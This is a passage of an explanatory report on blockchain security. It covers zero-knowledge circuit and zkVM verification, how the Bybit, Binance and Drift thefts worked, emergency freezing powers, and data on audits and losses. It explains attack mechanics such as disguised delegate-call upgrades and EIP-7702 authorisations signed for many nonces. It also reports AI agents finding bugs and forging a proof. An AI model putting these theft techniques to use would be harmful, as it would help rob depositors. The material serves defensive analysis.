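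In the example with four bits, the faulty circuit accepts both (0, 1, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0, 0) for v = 2. A correct circuit for splitting a number into bits would allow only one answer. The tool Picus finds missing equations by checking whether outputs are unique, so nobody has to write a specification. It uses an SMT solver to check whether two witnesses can satisfy the equations with the same inputs but different outputs. If they can't, the outputs are unique.

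Large systems of equations over finite fields are hard for solvers, so Picus often can't give an answer. *AC4* (2024), which presents a competing tool, reports that Picus settled 69% of the circuits in its test and took about six minutes on average.

A circuit that is supposed to add two numbers but always returns zero would pass a check for unique outputs, even though its outputs are wrong. *zkFuzz* (2025) describes a subtler case in a real circuit, whose programmer relied on an `assert` statement to ensure that one amount was greater than another. The program stops when the assertion fails, but the statement adds no equation to the circuit, so a cheater can ignore it. The paper's fuzzer found the flaw by comparing what the program accepts with what the equations accept.

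Language models are now good at this search too. zkSecurity's *Introducing zkvmBlast* links to instructions that helped AI coding agents find up to 66 of 70 known bugs when pointed at the faulty circuits, and up to 40 of 56 when given whole codebases. zkSecurity published the instructions, so a thief can also use them.

### Proving that a circuit imitates a processor

Developers increasingly use a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM) instead of writing circuits for each program. A zkVM's circuits imitate a processor, usually one with the RISC-V instruction set. A developer compiles an ordinary program for that processor, and the zkVM proves that it ran correctly. A zkVM that runs an implementation of the EVM is called a zkEVM. The Ethereum Foundation wants to use zkEVMs for Ethereum itself, so that computers can check a proof of each block instead of rerunning its transactions. A soundness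 flaw would then threaten the whole network instead of one rollup.

RISC-V has an official machine-readable specification, which makes it a good target for verification. For each instruction, one can prove in Lean that any witness accepted by the circuit describes the same changes to registers and memory as the specification. In October 2025 Succinct, the developer of the zkVM SP1 Hypercube, announced that it and the company Nethermind had done this for 62 instructions. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, counted 51 complete and correct proofs.

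| Instructions | Announced | Proved | Problems with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and logic | 41 | 40 | One theorem required the same value to be both 0 and 1 |
| Jumps and related instructions | 10 | 7 | Two had no theorem, and one theorem excluded some valid inputs |
| Reading and writing memory | 11 | 4 | Six proofs were unfinished, four of which also used the wrong specification; one instruction had no theorem |

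A copying error had given the theorem its contradictory requirements. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepted the proof, and the theorem would have been true of any circuit. Alexander Hicks, who leads the Foundation's verification work, found the error by having an AI agent list every theorem's assumptions and compare them with the RISC-V specification. The circuit turned out to be correct, and Gunton reports that the intended theorem was easy to prove.

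The theorem that excluded valid inputs did hide a bug. The instruction JALR adds two numbers to find the address of the next instruction, then sets the last bit of the result to zero. SP1 left out the second step, so it couldn't prove programs in which that bit was 1. The bug violated completeness, the property that every true statement has a proof, but nobody could have used it to prove something false. The SP1 team had set out to prove only soundness.

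Completeness would matter more if Ethereum required a proof for every block. An attacker could then stop the network from finalising blocks by sending a valid transaction that no honest prover can prove. The fuzzer zkvmBlast looks for such failures by running the same program on several zkVMs and a reference simulator. It found seven completeness and correctness bugs in SP1 and two other zkVMs. In one, a program adds 7 and 3 and writes the result to a register that always holds zero. RISC-V discards the 10, but two of the zkVMs couldn't prove the step.

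### What remains unproved

The Ethereum Foundation is funding a project, due to run until the end of 2026, to verify zkEVMs from the EVM implementation down to the cryptography. Much of it is unfinished:

| Part | What a proof has to show | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EVM implementation | It follows Ethereum's rules | The Foundation has funded a comparison of one implementation, revm, with KEVM |
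| Compiler | The RISC-V code does what the source code says | The usual compilers have no such proof |
| Circuits for single instructions | They match the RISC-V specification | Proved for most of SP1's instructions |
| Connections between circuits | They agree on shared values, and memory returns what the program last stored | Assumed in the SP1 proofs |
| Recursion, which combines many proofs into one | The combined proof is valid only if all its parts are | Each zkVM does this differently |
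| Proof system | If the verifier accepts, a valid witness exists | Partly formalised in Lean |

Researchers are working on several of these gaps. zkSecurity describes an experiment in which AI agents write RISC-V code directly and prove it correct in Lean, so no compiler is involved. Axiom, which develops the zkVM OpenVM, derives its Lean models from the production code to avoid the risk of verifying a different circuit. Least Authority's *Advancing zkVMs with Formal Verification* describes a grant for a detailed plan of the proofs for STIR and WHIR, two protocols used in newer proof systems. The proofs themselves are to follow.

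The code that checks proofs needs verification as well. OtterSec (2026) found that six zkVMs accepted false statements because of a mistake in how their verifiers computed random challenges. A verifier normally computes each challenge by hashing everything the prover has already claimed. These verifiers left some claims out of the hash, so a dishonest prover could see the challenge first and then choose a claim to fit it.

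The zkVMs also keep changing, and the Ethereum Foundation (2025) expects formal verification to reach its full potential only once their designs have settled. It has asked developers to provide two things by December 2026: a security argument for each zkVM's whole architecture, and 128-bit security, which means a forgery should take about 2¹²⁸ steps (Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis, 2026, in *zkEVM Security Sprint*).

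A flaw in Starknet, a rollup holding about $400 million, shows that a code change can undo earlier checks. Its proof software had passed an audit, and its developers had verified some of the circuits in Lean, but a later rewrite of the code introduced a soundness flaw. In June 2026, an AI auditor built by Axiom found the flaw from a general prompt and forged a proof that the unmodified verifiers accepted. The deposits were safe only because Starknet restricts who can submit proofs, and a thief would first have had to take control of the authorised prover.

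## Bybit, Binance and the powers to sign, upgrade and pause

A proof about a contract's code protects money only while the contract keeps running that code and its owners sign only what they mean to sign. In the two largest cryptocurrency thefts, from the exchanges Bybit and Binance, valid signatures from the victim's own keys authorised transactions that the thieves had written, so neither theft required a flaw in any contract.

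### Multisigs and replaceable code

A multisig is a wallet that needs signatures from several key holders. On Ethereum it is usually a contract that stores a list of addresses and a threshold. If the threshold is three out of five, a thief has to obtain three signatures, and the owners can lose two keys without losing access to the money.

Requiring several signatures protects best when the signers check transactions independently. If an attacker has a 5% chance of deceiving any one signer, the chance of deceiving three separately is 0.05³, or about 0.01%. But if all three use the same website to see what they are signing, an attacker who breaks into it can deceive them all. Bridges whose signing services share a data source have the same weakness.

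Many multisigs are also proxies. A proxy stores the address of the code it uses, often in its first storage slot:

```
slot 0: address of the current code

on every call:
    run the code at that address on this contract's own storage and balance
```

The last line is a delegate call, which runs another contract's code as if it were the proxy's own. That code can change anything in the proxy's storage, including slot 0. Writing a new address to slot 0 upgrades the proxy.

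Suppose a prover has shown that code A never pays out more than it owes. Whoever controls the upgrade key can replace A with code B, which could be a single function that sends all the assets to the caller. The theorem about A would still be true, but the money would now depend on B. Developers accept this risk because they can't repair immutable code, as Balancer's depositors learned.

### Bybit's hidden upgrade

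Bybit kept part of its customers' ether in a multisig wallet built with Safe, a widely used wallet system. On February 21, 2025, three signers approved what looked like a routine transfer to another Bybit wallet. Investigators hired by Bybit found that attackers had altered the code of Safe's website two days earlier. The altered code targeted only particular wallets, including Bybit's, so other users noticed nothing. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

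| | What the website showed | What the signers signed |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Another Bybit wallet | A contract belonging to the attackers |
| Ether sent | The amount of the transfer | None |
| Type of call | Ordinary | Delegate call |
| Effect | Moves ether | Writes a new address into slot 0 |

The attackers' contract had a `transfer` function, as token contracts do, but it only replaced the address in slot 0. The code at the new address let the attackers withdraw about 400,000 ether and some related tokens, worth about $1.5 billion in total.

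Runtime Verification had formally verified an early version of the Safe contract in 2019, including its signature checks. The theft didn't violate what had been verified about those checks, because the signatures were genuine. The missing rule was that an ordinary payment must leave slot 0 unchanged. Later versions of Safe let owners install a guard, a contract that inspects each transaction and can reject it, for example if the transaction makes a delegate call to unknown code.

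A withdrawal limit in the wallet's own code would not have helped, since the attackers replaced that code. A one-day delay before any delegate call would have given Bybit time to cancel, but only if somebody had inspected the waiting transaction with software other than Safe's website. Delegate calls can replace the wallet's code by design, and an AI agent reading the contract could easily have noticed this, but the hard part of the attack was getting three people to sign such a call.

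### Binance's own signatures

On October 29, 2026, attackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) summarises the company's account. In June, an engineer downloaded malware while trying to install an AI coding tool. Binance replaced the device, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's team. In September they offered another engineer a fake job, and the "assignment" for the second interview contained malicious code. They controlled two more devices by October 20, and on October 29 they reached the tools that operate the exchange's wallets. They used stolen credentials to get an internal signing service to approve the first payments, worth almost $400 million.

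An exchange pays out withdrawals day and night, so it keeps some of its money in hot wallets, where a computer signs transactions without human approval. An attacker who can send requests to that computer doesn't need the keys. Binance found no evidence that any keys had leaked, according to Heffernan (2026), in *Binance*.

*How the Binance hack happened on-chain on Ethereum* (Tomlin, 2026) points out that the blockchain records the signatures but not how the attackers obtained them. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) gives the fullest technical account. The attackers began with ordinary payments on several networks, including 18,270 bitcoin. For the main Ethereum wallet, Binance 14, they used EIP-7702, a feature that since May 2025 has let a user account sign an authorisation to run a contract's code. The authorisation stays in force until the same key signs another,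 which is convenient for combining several payments into one transaction.

An authorisation works only if it contains the account's nonce, a running count of its transactions. Binance 14 was sending withdrawals constantly, so the attackers couldn't know what the nonce would be when their authorisation arrived. They got fifty signed with the wallet's key, one for each nonce from 18,914,775 to 18,914,824, and the 35th matched.

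| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:05 | Binance's wallets start sending ordinary payments to the attackers |
| 20:20:59 | The attackers submit fifty authorisations for Binance 14, and one takes effect |
| 20:24:23 | One transaction takes about 167,000 ether and 63 kinds of token, worth $2.53 billion |
| 20:24:47 | Another wallet, Binance 16, sends 28,000 ether in an ordinary payment |
| 21:29 | Binance announces that users' funds are safe |
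| 00:10:35 | Binance cancels the authorisation |

Azuma (2026), in *币安60亿美元惊天窃案流程全复盘*, takes the fifty signatures as evidence that the attackers didn't have the key, since a thief with the key could have controlled the nonce precisely. This argument is weak because Binance's withdrawals would have kept changing the nonce for that thief too. Azuma's better argument is that wallets on networks with different kinds of signature sent money at almost the same time, which suggests that the attackers controlled a system above all of these wallets. Binance's later account supports this.

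Binance 14 also owned a contract that held USDC, a dollar token. The contract allowed only Binance 14 to move the money, and the attackers, now acting as Binance 14, took 823 million USDC. A proof that only the owner can withdraw from this contract would have held throughout the theft.

The authorisation remained in force for nearly four hours, while Binance's own operations kept sending money to the wallet. Binance says it lost time working out how to revoke the attackers' access. Donnelly notes that changing keys doesn't cancel an authorisation, so giving the signing service a new key would not have been enough. The company has since hired three security firms to review its systems, according to Bulusu (2026), in *Binance taps Google's Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach*.

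A withdrawal limit would have reduced the loss. Suppose the money in Binance 14 had been in a contract with an allowance of $200 million that refills at $200 million an hour. By the bound from the section on bridges, the attackers could have taken at most $300 million if Binance had stopped them within half an hour, or about $970 million while the authorisation was in force. Without a limit, they took more than $3.3 billion through this wallet.

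The limit would have to be enforced by a contract account, because the key of a user account can always sign a payment that bypasses the delegated code. Raising the limit would have to require keys that the signing service can't use. Bitcoin doesn't run such contracts, so the exchange would have needed other controls for its bitcoin.

No AI agent could have found this theft by reading contracts. According to Donnelly, the exchange Bitget lost $387 million the same way five weeks earlier, so other companies' signing systems probably have similar weaknesses.

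### Drift's administrators

Drift, a trading protocol on the Solana network, had withdrawal limits when attackers took about $285 million from it on April 1, 2026 (Greig gives $290 million). By Drift's account, the attackers spent about six months preparing the theft. They first approached the project's contributors in autumn 2025 and used fake companies to win their trust. They then got members of Drift's Security Council, a multisig with administrative powers, to sign transactions whose effect the signers misunderstood.

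A signed transaction on Solana normally expires within a couple of minutes. The attackers used a feature called a durable nonce, which keeps a signature valid until somebody uses it, so they could collect the signatures in advance and take over the council's powers when they were ready. They then made a worthless token acceptable as collateral, removed the withdrawal limits and took real assets.

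The council's decisions took effect immediately. If changes to collateral and limits had required a two-day delay, everyone could have seen them before any money left. A prover can check a rule such as one that lets a limit fall at once but rise only if somebody announced the increase at least two days earlier. The rule must also cover code upgrades and changes to the delay itself, or the attackers could remove the delay first.

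### Pauses, delays and circuit breakers

A pause function lets an authorised person make a contract reject withdrawals or trades. Most thefts from DeFi protocols happen in one atomic transaction, so a pause usually comes too late for the first pool, but it can still protect the next one. Thieves emptied most of Curve's CRV pool six hours after the first theft, and a working pause would have given the rescuers a simpler option than racing to exploit the pool themselves.

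A delay on upgrades protects users from the administrators. But it also slows down repairs, and announcing a repair tells attackers where the flaw is. Hints about where to look helped GPT-5.2 exploit more flaws in the EVMbench tests. A sensible compromise is to let a small group pause the contract immediately but make upgrades wait, so that a thief with the pause key can lock up the money but can't take it.

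A circuit breaker triggers automatically. Under ERC-7265, a 2023 proposal for a common circuit breaker standard, a protocol sends all outgoing tokens through a separate contract that tracks how much of each token has left recently. If the amount exceeds a threshold, the contract either rejects further withdrawals or temporarily holds the tokens.

The attacker who drained Euler's DAI pool put in 30 million DAI and withdrew 38.9 million, so the net outflow was the depositors' entire 8.9 million. A breaker that capped net outflow at 30% would have limited the attacker's gain to about 2.7 million. Holding the tokens back would have worked as well as rejecting the withdrawal, because the attacker needed them in the same transaction to repay the flash loan.

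Depositors who hear of a problem and rush to withdraw will trigger a circuit breaker just as a theft would. Anyone with a large enough deposit can also trigger it deliberately to cause trouble. In a lending protocol, a breaker that stops liquidators from receiving collateral could increase losses if prices fall in the meantime. A thief who knows the threshold can stay just below it, although the slower theft gives defenders more time.

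### Checking an invariant during each transaction

A contract can also check its own rules. For an exchange pool like Balancer's, the check might be:

```
before = valuePerShare()
carry out the swap
require(valuePerShare() >= before)
```

The first swap in the example with 18 units of osETH would have failed this check and reverted, even if nobody had understood the rounding error or proved anything about the code. But a real pool would need a small tolerance so that harmless rounding doesn't block ordinary trades.

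A proof shows in advance that no transaction can break the rule, while a runtime check stops any transaction that would break it. The check uses gas on every call, so the calculation has to be small. For instance, a contract can't add up a million users' balances after each withdrawal, so it has to keep a running total and rely on that total being correct.

A badly chosen check can also do more harm than a badly chosen theorem. Tong tried to prove that the balances WETH records always add up to exactly the ether it holds, but the proof failed because anyone can force extra ether onto the contract. The failed proof did no damage, but if WETH had enforced this equality at the end of every call, someone could have locked up everybody's money by forcing in the smallest unit of ether, which would have made all later withdrawals revert.

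In *Demystifying Invariant Effectiveness for Securing Smart Contracts*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how well such checks work. They collected 23 kinds of invariant that well-known protocols use or security experts recommend. Their tool, Trace2Inv, reads a contract's past transactions and adapts the invariants to them. For example, it can limit each withdrawal to the largest amount anyone has previously withdrawn in one call.

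They applied the tool to 42 contracts involved in 27 thefts on Ethereum. The most effective single kind of check would have blocked 18 of the thefts. Combinations of checks would have blocked up to 23, and the lowest false alarm rate they report for combinations was 0.32%. At that rate, a contract with 10,000 honest transactions would reject 32 of them. A trader might try again with a smaller amount, but a borrower trying to avoid liquidation may not have time.

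Most of the checks still worked when Chen, Liu and colleagues considered attackers who knew about them. But changes to the network can weaken a check. One common rule accepts calls only from user accounts, because attackers normally work through contracts. Since EIP-7702, user accounts can run contract code too, which weakens the rule. The rule also prevents honest developers from writing contracts that call the protected one.

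The exchange's keys had signed every payment in the Binance theft, so none of these checks would have detected it from the form of the payments alone, though a check on the amount could have.

### Freezing stolen assets

Once assets have left a contract, stopping the thief depends on who controls the assets or the network.

| Theft | Who intervened | What they could do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
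| Cetus, May 2025 | Sui's validators | Refuse transactions from the thief's addresses | Froze about $162 million of $223 million |
| Balancer, November 2025 | Balancer's administrators | Pause pools, but only for a limited time after deployment | Paused newer pools; many older ones stayed open |
| Binance, October 2026 | Issuers of dollar tokens | Block addresses in the token contracts | Froze most of the $2.84 billion that the thieves could no longer move |
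| Binance, October 2026 | Arbitrum's Security Council | Replace the network's code | Moved 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB out of the thieves' reach |

Balancer had put a time limit on its power to pause so that users would not have to trust the administrators indefinitely. That power expired as intended while the flaw was still in the code.

In the Binance case, Tether blocked the stolen USDT within 37 minutes, according to Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026). Circle, which issues USDC, froze the stolen USDC soon after. Basis Desk puts the amount at $823 million, while Weeks and Kharif (2026), in *Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto*, put it at $1.1 billion. The smaller figure matches the amount taken through Binance 14, so it may leave out USDC on other networks.

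In total, issuers and the council froze about 44% of the stolen money, compared with about 3% recovered after the Bybit theft. The difference is mostly due to what the thieves took. Bybit lost mainly ether, which has no issuer to freeze it, while about half of Binance's loss was in dollar tokens, according to The Straits Times' *Gone in 20 minutes, how the biggest heist in crypto history unfolded* (2026). 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026) links to a report that the Binance thieves had already exchanged about 80% of the stolen SOL, Solana's currency, for bitcoin to avoid a freeze. Donnelly estimates that they held $3.33 billion in assets that nobody can freeze.

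The security firm Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions through 12,000 wallets, with money reaching a new wallet every 25 seconds on average (Greig). An issuer that waits for a court order, as Circle usually did until recently, has little chance of catching money that moves this fast.

Getting frozen money back takes much longer. Tether can destroy blocked tokens and issue new ones to the victim, but Circle's contract has no automatic way to do this. The issuer sets the terms. Bittok lost $50 million in 2020, and a lawyer for Tether told Bittok's buyer that reissuing the frozen tokens would carry a 20% fee, according to CoinLab's *Tether sought 20% fees to return frozen USDT, Bloomberg says* (2026). On December 1, a court in Abu Dhabi gave holders of money from the Binance theft six weeks to hand it over, according to Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack*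 (2026). The recovered assets stay separate while the parties dispute who owns them.

### Who controls the emergency powers

Any nine of the 12 members of Arbitrum's Security Council can change the rollup's code in an emergency. About four hours after the Binance theft began, the council replaced the contract on Ethereum that passes transactions to Arbitrum. The new code sent two transactions from the thieves' address without their key, and the council then restored the old code.

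Bybit's attackers had used the same kind of power. They replaced a contract's code and used the new code to move ether without its owner's consent. The two cases differed in who had the signatures and why they used them, which a prover can't determine from the code. On Arbitrum, nobody can prove that only the holder of a key can move the money at its address, because nine people acting together can move it without the key.

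Releasing the ether and ARB to Binance requires another temporary upgrade, which ARB holders have to approve this time. Binance expected the process to take about 49 days. In December the vote passed its quorum of 150 million ARB, with 160.6 million in favour, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). Binance has promised to cover the council's members and others against legal claims, without an upper limit (品傳媒), which suggests that people who can freeze funds risk being sued for freezing them or for returning them to the wrong owner.

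At prices from early November, the council saved about $30 million, or half a percent of what the thieves took. Suppose a network holds $10 billion and its council saves $30 million a year. If an attacker who captured the council could steal everything, the council's power would prevent more losses than it caused, on average, only if the chance of capture were below 0.3% a year. The real calculation is more favourable, since a council can also repair flaws before anyone exploits them, and a thief might not get away with everything. But Drift's Security Council was also supposed to protect its users, and nobody can measure the chance of capture to within a fraction of a percent.

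Fear of AI is already leading people to use these powers before an attack happens. On October 2, 2026, Arbitrum's council blocked the activation of new contracts written for Stylus, a system that lets developers use languages other than Solidity. 채 (2026) reports in *아비트럼, AI 공격 우려에 스타일러스 신규 활성화 차단…기존 계약은 그대로 작동* that the council was worried about AI attacks and that existing contracts kept working. Blocking new contracts early may prevent a loss that no freeze could reverse, but it also lets a few people decide on short notice what everyone else may build, based on a threat that outsiders can't easily check.

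Users of most layer-2 networks, which process transactions on top of another blockchain, have little protection against a bad upgrade. The tracking site L2BEAT found that 79 of 83 such networks give users no time to leave before an upgrade takes effect (Basis Desk).

Formal verification can limit what the holders of these powers are able to do, though it can't make them honest or careful. A prover can check that a pause lasts at most a week and moves no money, that nobody can extend it without a vote, and that users can withdraw before any upgrade takes effect. Under those limits, a captured council could inconvenience users but couldn't steal their money. The council also couldn't have taken the ether back from Binance's thieves, because that would require the power to move anyone's money.

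## Losses in audited, formally verified and unaudited protocols

If audits and proofs prevent thefts, protocols that have them should lose less than similar protocols that don't. Testing this requires data on both groups, but most published records list only victims. Beyer compared 23,818 findings from the public audit reports of 22 firms with 218 thefts between January 2022 and March 2026. The victims lost $7.76 billion in total, and 105 of them had a public audit before the theft.

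### What caused the losses

The last column of the table gives the share of audit findings in the same category, where Beyer lists one.

| Cause | Thefts | Loss (millions) | Share of losses | Share of audit findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen private keys | 45 | $1,894 | 24.4% | – |
| Phishing and social engineering | 12 | $1,511 | 19.5% | – |
| Access control | 30 | $994 | 12.8% | 9.8% |
| Manipulated oracles and prices | 43 | $666 | 8.6% | 4.3% |
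| Bridge flaws | 4 | $593 | 7.6% | 3.7% |
| Faulty signature checks and replayed messages | 2 | $516 | 6.6% | 3.3% |
| Logic errors | 37 | $298 | 3.8% | 14.6% |
| Arithmetic errors | 7 | $288 | 3.7% | 5.4% |
| Flash loans | 5 | $266 | 3.4% | – |
| Reentrancy | 14 | $256 | 3.3% | 2.1% |
| Tampering with software the victim relied on | 7 | $243 | 3.1% | – |
| Governance attacks | 5 | $206 | 2.7% | – |

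Seven further thefts, worth about $33 million together, had other causes.

Beyer attributes the mismatch between the last two columns to the scope of audits. Auditors review source code, which doesn't show who might steal a key or deceive a signer. Some of the mismatch could also exist because audits work. Developers usually fix what auditors report, so the flaws that auditors find most easily should be rare in later thefts.

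In the abstract, Beyer attributes 49.6% of the losses to stolen keys, phishing and social engineering, but the first two rows of the table add up to only 43.9%. The 49.6% also includes software tampering and governance attacks, in which somebody gains enough votes to pass a harmful decision. Beyer groups these four causes as "human-vector" attacks.

Even the 49.6% share may be too low. Beyer attributes $502 million of 2022 losses to the four causes, but the Ronin bridge alone lost $624 million that year to stolen signing keys. Beyer describes Ronin as a human-vector attack but must have counted it under another cause, probably access control. Moving Ronin's loss into the four causes would raise their share to about 58%.

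A few thefts determine all these percentages. The eight largest account for 50.6% of the losses. Adding only the Binance theft of October 2026 to Beyer's data would raise the human-vector share of losses from 49.6% to 72%. The number of thefts is less sensitive to such outliers, and human-vector attacks make up 32% of thefts.

### Stolen keys inside and outside DeFi

*The Ecosystem Vulnerability Scoreboard*, from the bug bounty company Immunefi, seems to contradict Beyer. It reports that stolen keys fell from 32.2% of DeFi losses in 2023 to 8.1% in 2025, while Beyer attributes 70.8% of all losses in 2025 to human-vector attacks.

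Most of the difference comes from exchanges such as Bybit, which Immunefi reports separately from its DeFi figures. The table combines the two groups. "Infrastructure failures" are stolen keys, database attacks and other breakdowns in operational security.

| 2025 | All losses (millions) | Infrastructure failures (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeFi protocols | $680 | $70 | 10% |
| Exchanges and other custodians | $1,800 | $1,600 | 89% |
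| Both | $2,480 | $1,670 | 67% |

The combined 67% is close to Beyer's figure, although the categories differ slightly. Exchanges were the victims in only 20 of 191 thefts in 2024 and 2025 but lost 54.6% of the money stolen, according to Immunefi's *What an Onchain Hack Actually Costs*.

Immunefi attributes 89% of DeFi losses in 2025 to flaws in the protocols' own logic, a kind of flaw that a proof about the code can rule out. Cetus and Balancer account for about half of the year's total, and trying to prove one short property of each protocol could have exposed its flaw.

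Immunefi also reports that DeFi losses fell from $2.62 billion in 2022 to $680 million in 2025, and credits audits, bug bounties and better-tested components. But by its own figures, most of the decline came from bridges, which accounted for 73% of losses in 2022 and 3% in 2025, when there was no huge bridge theft. Losses outside bridges fell only from about $710 million to $660 million, though Immunefi points out that DeFi protocols held more money by 2025, so the improvement was somewhat larger than it looks. Another large bridge theft followed in April 2026, when KelpDAO's bridge lost $292 million.

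Operational failures again accounted for a high share of losses in the first half of 2026. The security company Blockaid attributes 74% of the period's $1.1 billion in losses to such failures, according to Unchained (2026). Two DeFi protocols, KelpDAO and Drift, account for almost three-quarters of these operational losses.

Immunefi counted 207 thefts totaling $972 million in the first half of 2026, according to The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* (2026). That is more than twice the number of thefts it counted in all of 2025. Cheaper automated searches could explain the rise, but so could more thorough record-keeping.

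CertiK's totals, which are the most recent and also count phishing, put losses at about $9.2 billion by the end of October, according to 品傳媒's *CertiK：2026年加密貨幣駭損達92億美元創紀錄 10月單月65億美元* (2026). *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (Rivas, 2026) reports that November added $268 million, including $208 million from 11 wallet breaches. This brings the 11-month total to about $9.5 billion, or about $3.2 billion without the $6.3 billion from Binance. These are gross losses, so they include the $3.03 billion of October's losses that victims and companies had recovered or frozen by the end of that month.

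### Why a list of victims can't show what audits do

The 105 audited protocols in Beyer's data made up roughly 48% of the victims and lost about $4.3 billion, or 55% of the total. One can't tell from these shares whether audits reduce the risk of theft without also knowing how many audited and unaudited protocols were not robbed.

| Audited protocols in existence | Unaudited protocols in existence | Audited protocols robbed | Unaudited protocols robbed |
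|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 520 | 20% | 10% |
| 480 | 520 | 10% | 10% |
| 960 | 520 | 5% | 10% |

Every row uses the same list of victims, but audited protocols are twice as likely to lose money in the top row and half as likely in the bottom row.

How much money audited protocols hold matters too. If they held 80% of all deposits and suffered 55% of the losses, each dollar in them would be about a third as likely to be lost as a dollar elsewhere. The 55% also depends heavily on one theft, from Bybit, without which audited victims account for 45% of the losses.

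Beyer likewise rejects the conclusion that audits don't work, and argues that nine of the 12 largest thefts from audited victims had causes outside the scope of an ordinary audit. That count is slightly too generous to auditors, because one of the nine must be the theft from Fei and Rari. Beyer's own table attributes that theft to reentrancy, a flaw auditors routinely look for.

Halborn, which sells audits, gives figures much more favorable to them. It reports that only 20% of the 100 largest DeFi thefts from 2014 to 2024 hit audited protocols, and that these thefts made up 10.8% of the money lost, or about $1.16 billion. But eight bridges and DeFi protocols that Beyer lists as audited lost about $1.5 billion in the same period, so Halborn and Beyer probably define "audited" differently. A protocol could count as audited if it had any audit, or only if auditors had examined the code that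 the thief exploited. Halborn's period also includes years when few protocols had audits, which lowers the audited share of victims whether or not audits help.

### Comparing victims with protocols that nobody robbed

The October 2025 revision of *Auditing Smart Contracts* (Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues, 2023) follows 4,108 protocols launched between January 2020 and January 2025. About 46% were audited before launch, and about 4% were breached within six months of launch.

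If 46% of all protocols were audited, Beyer's list of victims would imply that thieves robbed audited protocols about 8% more often than others, while Halborn's list would imply about 70% less often. Neither figure is a sound estimate because the lists cover different periods and kinds of victim, but the difference shows that the result depends heavily on the choice of list.

Landsman and colleagues found in their simplest comparison that audited protocols suffered more breaches than unaudited ones. They attribute this to selection, meaning that protocols that buy audits differ from others in ways that also affect their risk. Protocols that used oracles, ran on several blockchains or held more money at launch were more likely to have an audit. If such protocols had an 8% chance of a breach without an audit, and simpler, unaudited ones had a 4% chance, an audit that halved the risk would make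 the two groups look equally safe.

Landsman and colleagues try to correct for this in two ways. They match each audited protocol with a similar unaudited one, using features such as oracles, funding and the number of blockchains. They also use an event that led some protocols to buy audits for reasons unrelated to their own risk. In August 2022 the FBI advised investors to check whether a DeFi protocol had an audit, and protocols governed by their token holders became about 11 percentage points more likely to get one. With either method, audits had no statistically significant association with later breaches or the size of losses.

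This doesn't show that audits have no effect. A breach rate of 4% means only about 160 breaches. Even if developers had bought audits at random, chance alone could make the breach rate of audited protocols look about a quarter lower or a third higher than that of the others. So if audits prevented one breach in five, a study of this size would usually miss the effect. Matching also can't correct for unrecorded differences, such as code complexity. And some breaches have nothing to do with code. If these make up a third of the total, as in Beyer's data, audits that prevented half of the rest would reduce the total by only a third.

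The quality of the auditor may matter more than whether a protocol has one. Landsman and colleagues report that audits by the firms with the largest market share were associated with fewer breaches and smaller losses in some but not all of their tests. One of these tests relies on the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, after which teams with a public code repository bought fewer audits from top firms, presumably because they could check more of the code themselves. From this the paper estimates that a top-tier audit changes the risk of a breach by −1.71. The equations suggest that this figure is a change in probability, but a fall of 171 percentage points is impossible. The direction of the effect is also uncertain, because ChatGPT may also have helped attackers read public code.

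The paper also finds fewer breaches after protocols start a bug bounty programme, and again uses the release of ChatGPT to support this. But the test of top-tier audits assumes that the release affected breaches only by changing who bought such audits, and the test of bounties assumes that it did so only by changing who offered them. The two assumptions can't both be true if audits and bounties both reduce breaches.

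### What tools would have caught

A more direct way to measure a tool is to run it on contracts that attackers later exploited. In *Smart Contract and DeFi Security*, Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues ran five automated tools on contracts from 127 attacks that had caused $2.3 billion in losses. The tools were Slither, Mythril, ConFuzzius, Solhint and Oyente, the early symbolic execution tool that flagged The DAO.

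The tools could have prevented 11 of the attacks (8%), which caused $149 million in losses. All 11 used reentrancy, and Slither detected every one. Mythril and ConFuzzius each detected one, while Oyente and Solhint detected none. Slither also produced many other warnings, including possible reentrancy in 69 cases that played no part in the attacks. Chaliasos and colleagues did not check most of the warnings but assume that few pointed to exploitable flaws, because attackers would otherwise have used them.

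The low score is mainly due to what the tools are designed to detect. Missing checks or missing logic caused 42 of the attacks and manipulated oracles caused another 29, and none of the five tools covers either category. A tool can detect reentrancy without any information about a contract's purpose, but it can't detect a missing check without information about which checks the contract needs.

Chaliasos and colleagues estimate that tools that test or prove properties stated in a specification, including formal verification, might have prevented 47 of the attacks (37%), worth $1.1 billion. They did not run such tools but counted every attack in two categories, the 42 with missing checks or logic and the five with logic errors. The estimate therefore assumes that somebody would have written the right property every time. Balancer's developers had proofs but still lacked the right property.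 However, the estimate also excludes all the oracle attacks, and a rule about extractable value could have exposed some of them.

The paper also counts 75 attacks (59%) as preventable by the two kinds of tool combined. This figure appears to include every attack of a type that the five automated tools look for, including those they missed. If the automated tools are credited only with the 11 attacks they detected, the combined total is at most 58 (46%).

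In a survey for the same paper, 59% of developers and 48% of auditors used at least one tool that checks stated properties. Only 49 people answered, mostly from leading protocols and audit firms, so the share among all developers is probably lower. The SCONE-bench results suggest that AI agents have since become much better than the five automated tools at finding flaws without a specification, though that benchmark uses a different set of contracts.

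### Losses among formally verified protocols

None of these loss records separates formally verified protocols from the rest. Landsman and colleagues treat formal verification as one of the methods an auditor may use, so they count a protocol as audited whether it has a machine-checked proof or had a week of manual review. That leaves only the few cases described in earlier sections.

| Victim | Loss | What somebody had proved | Was the flaw within the proved properties? |
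|---|---|---|---|
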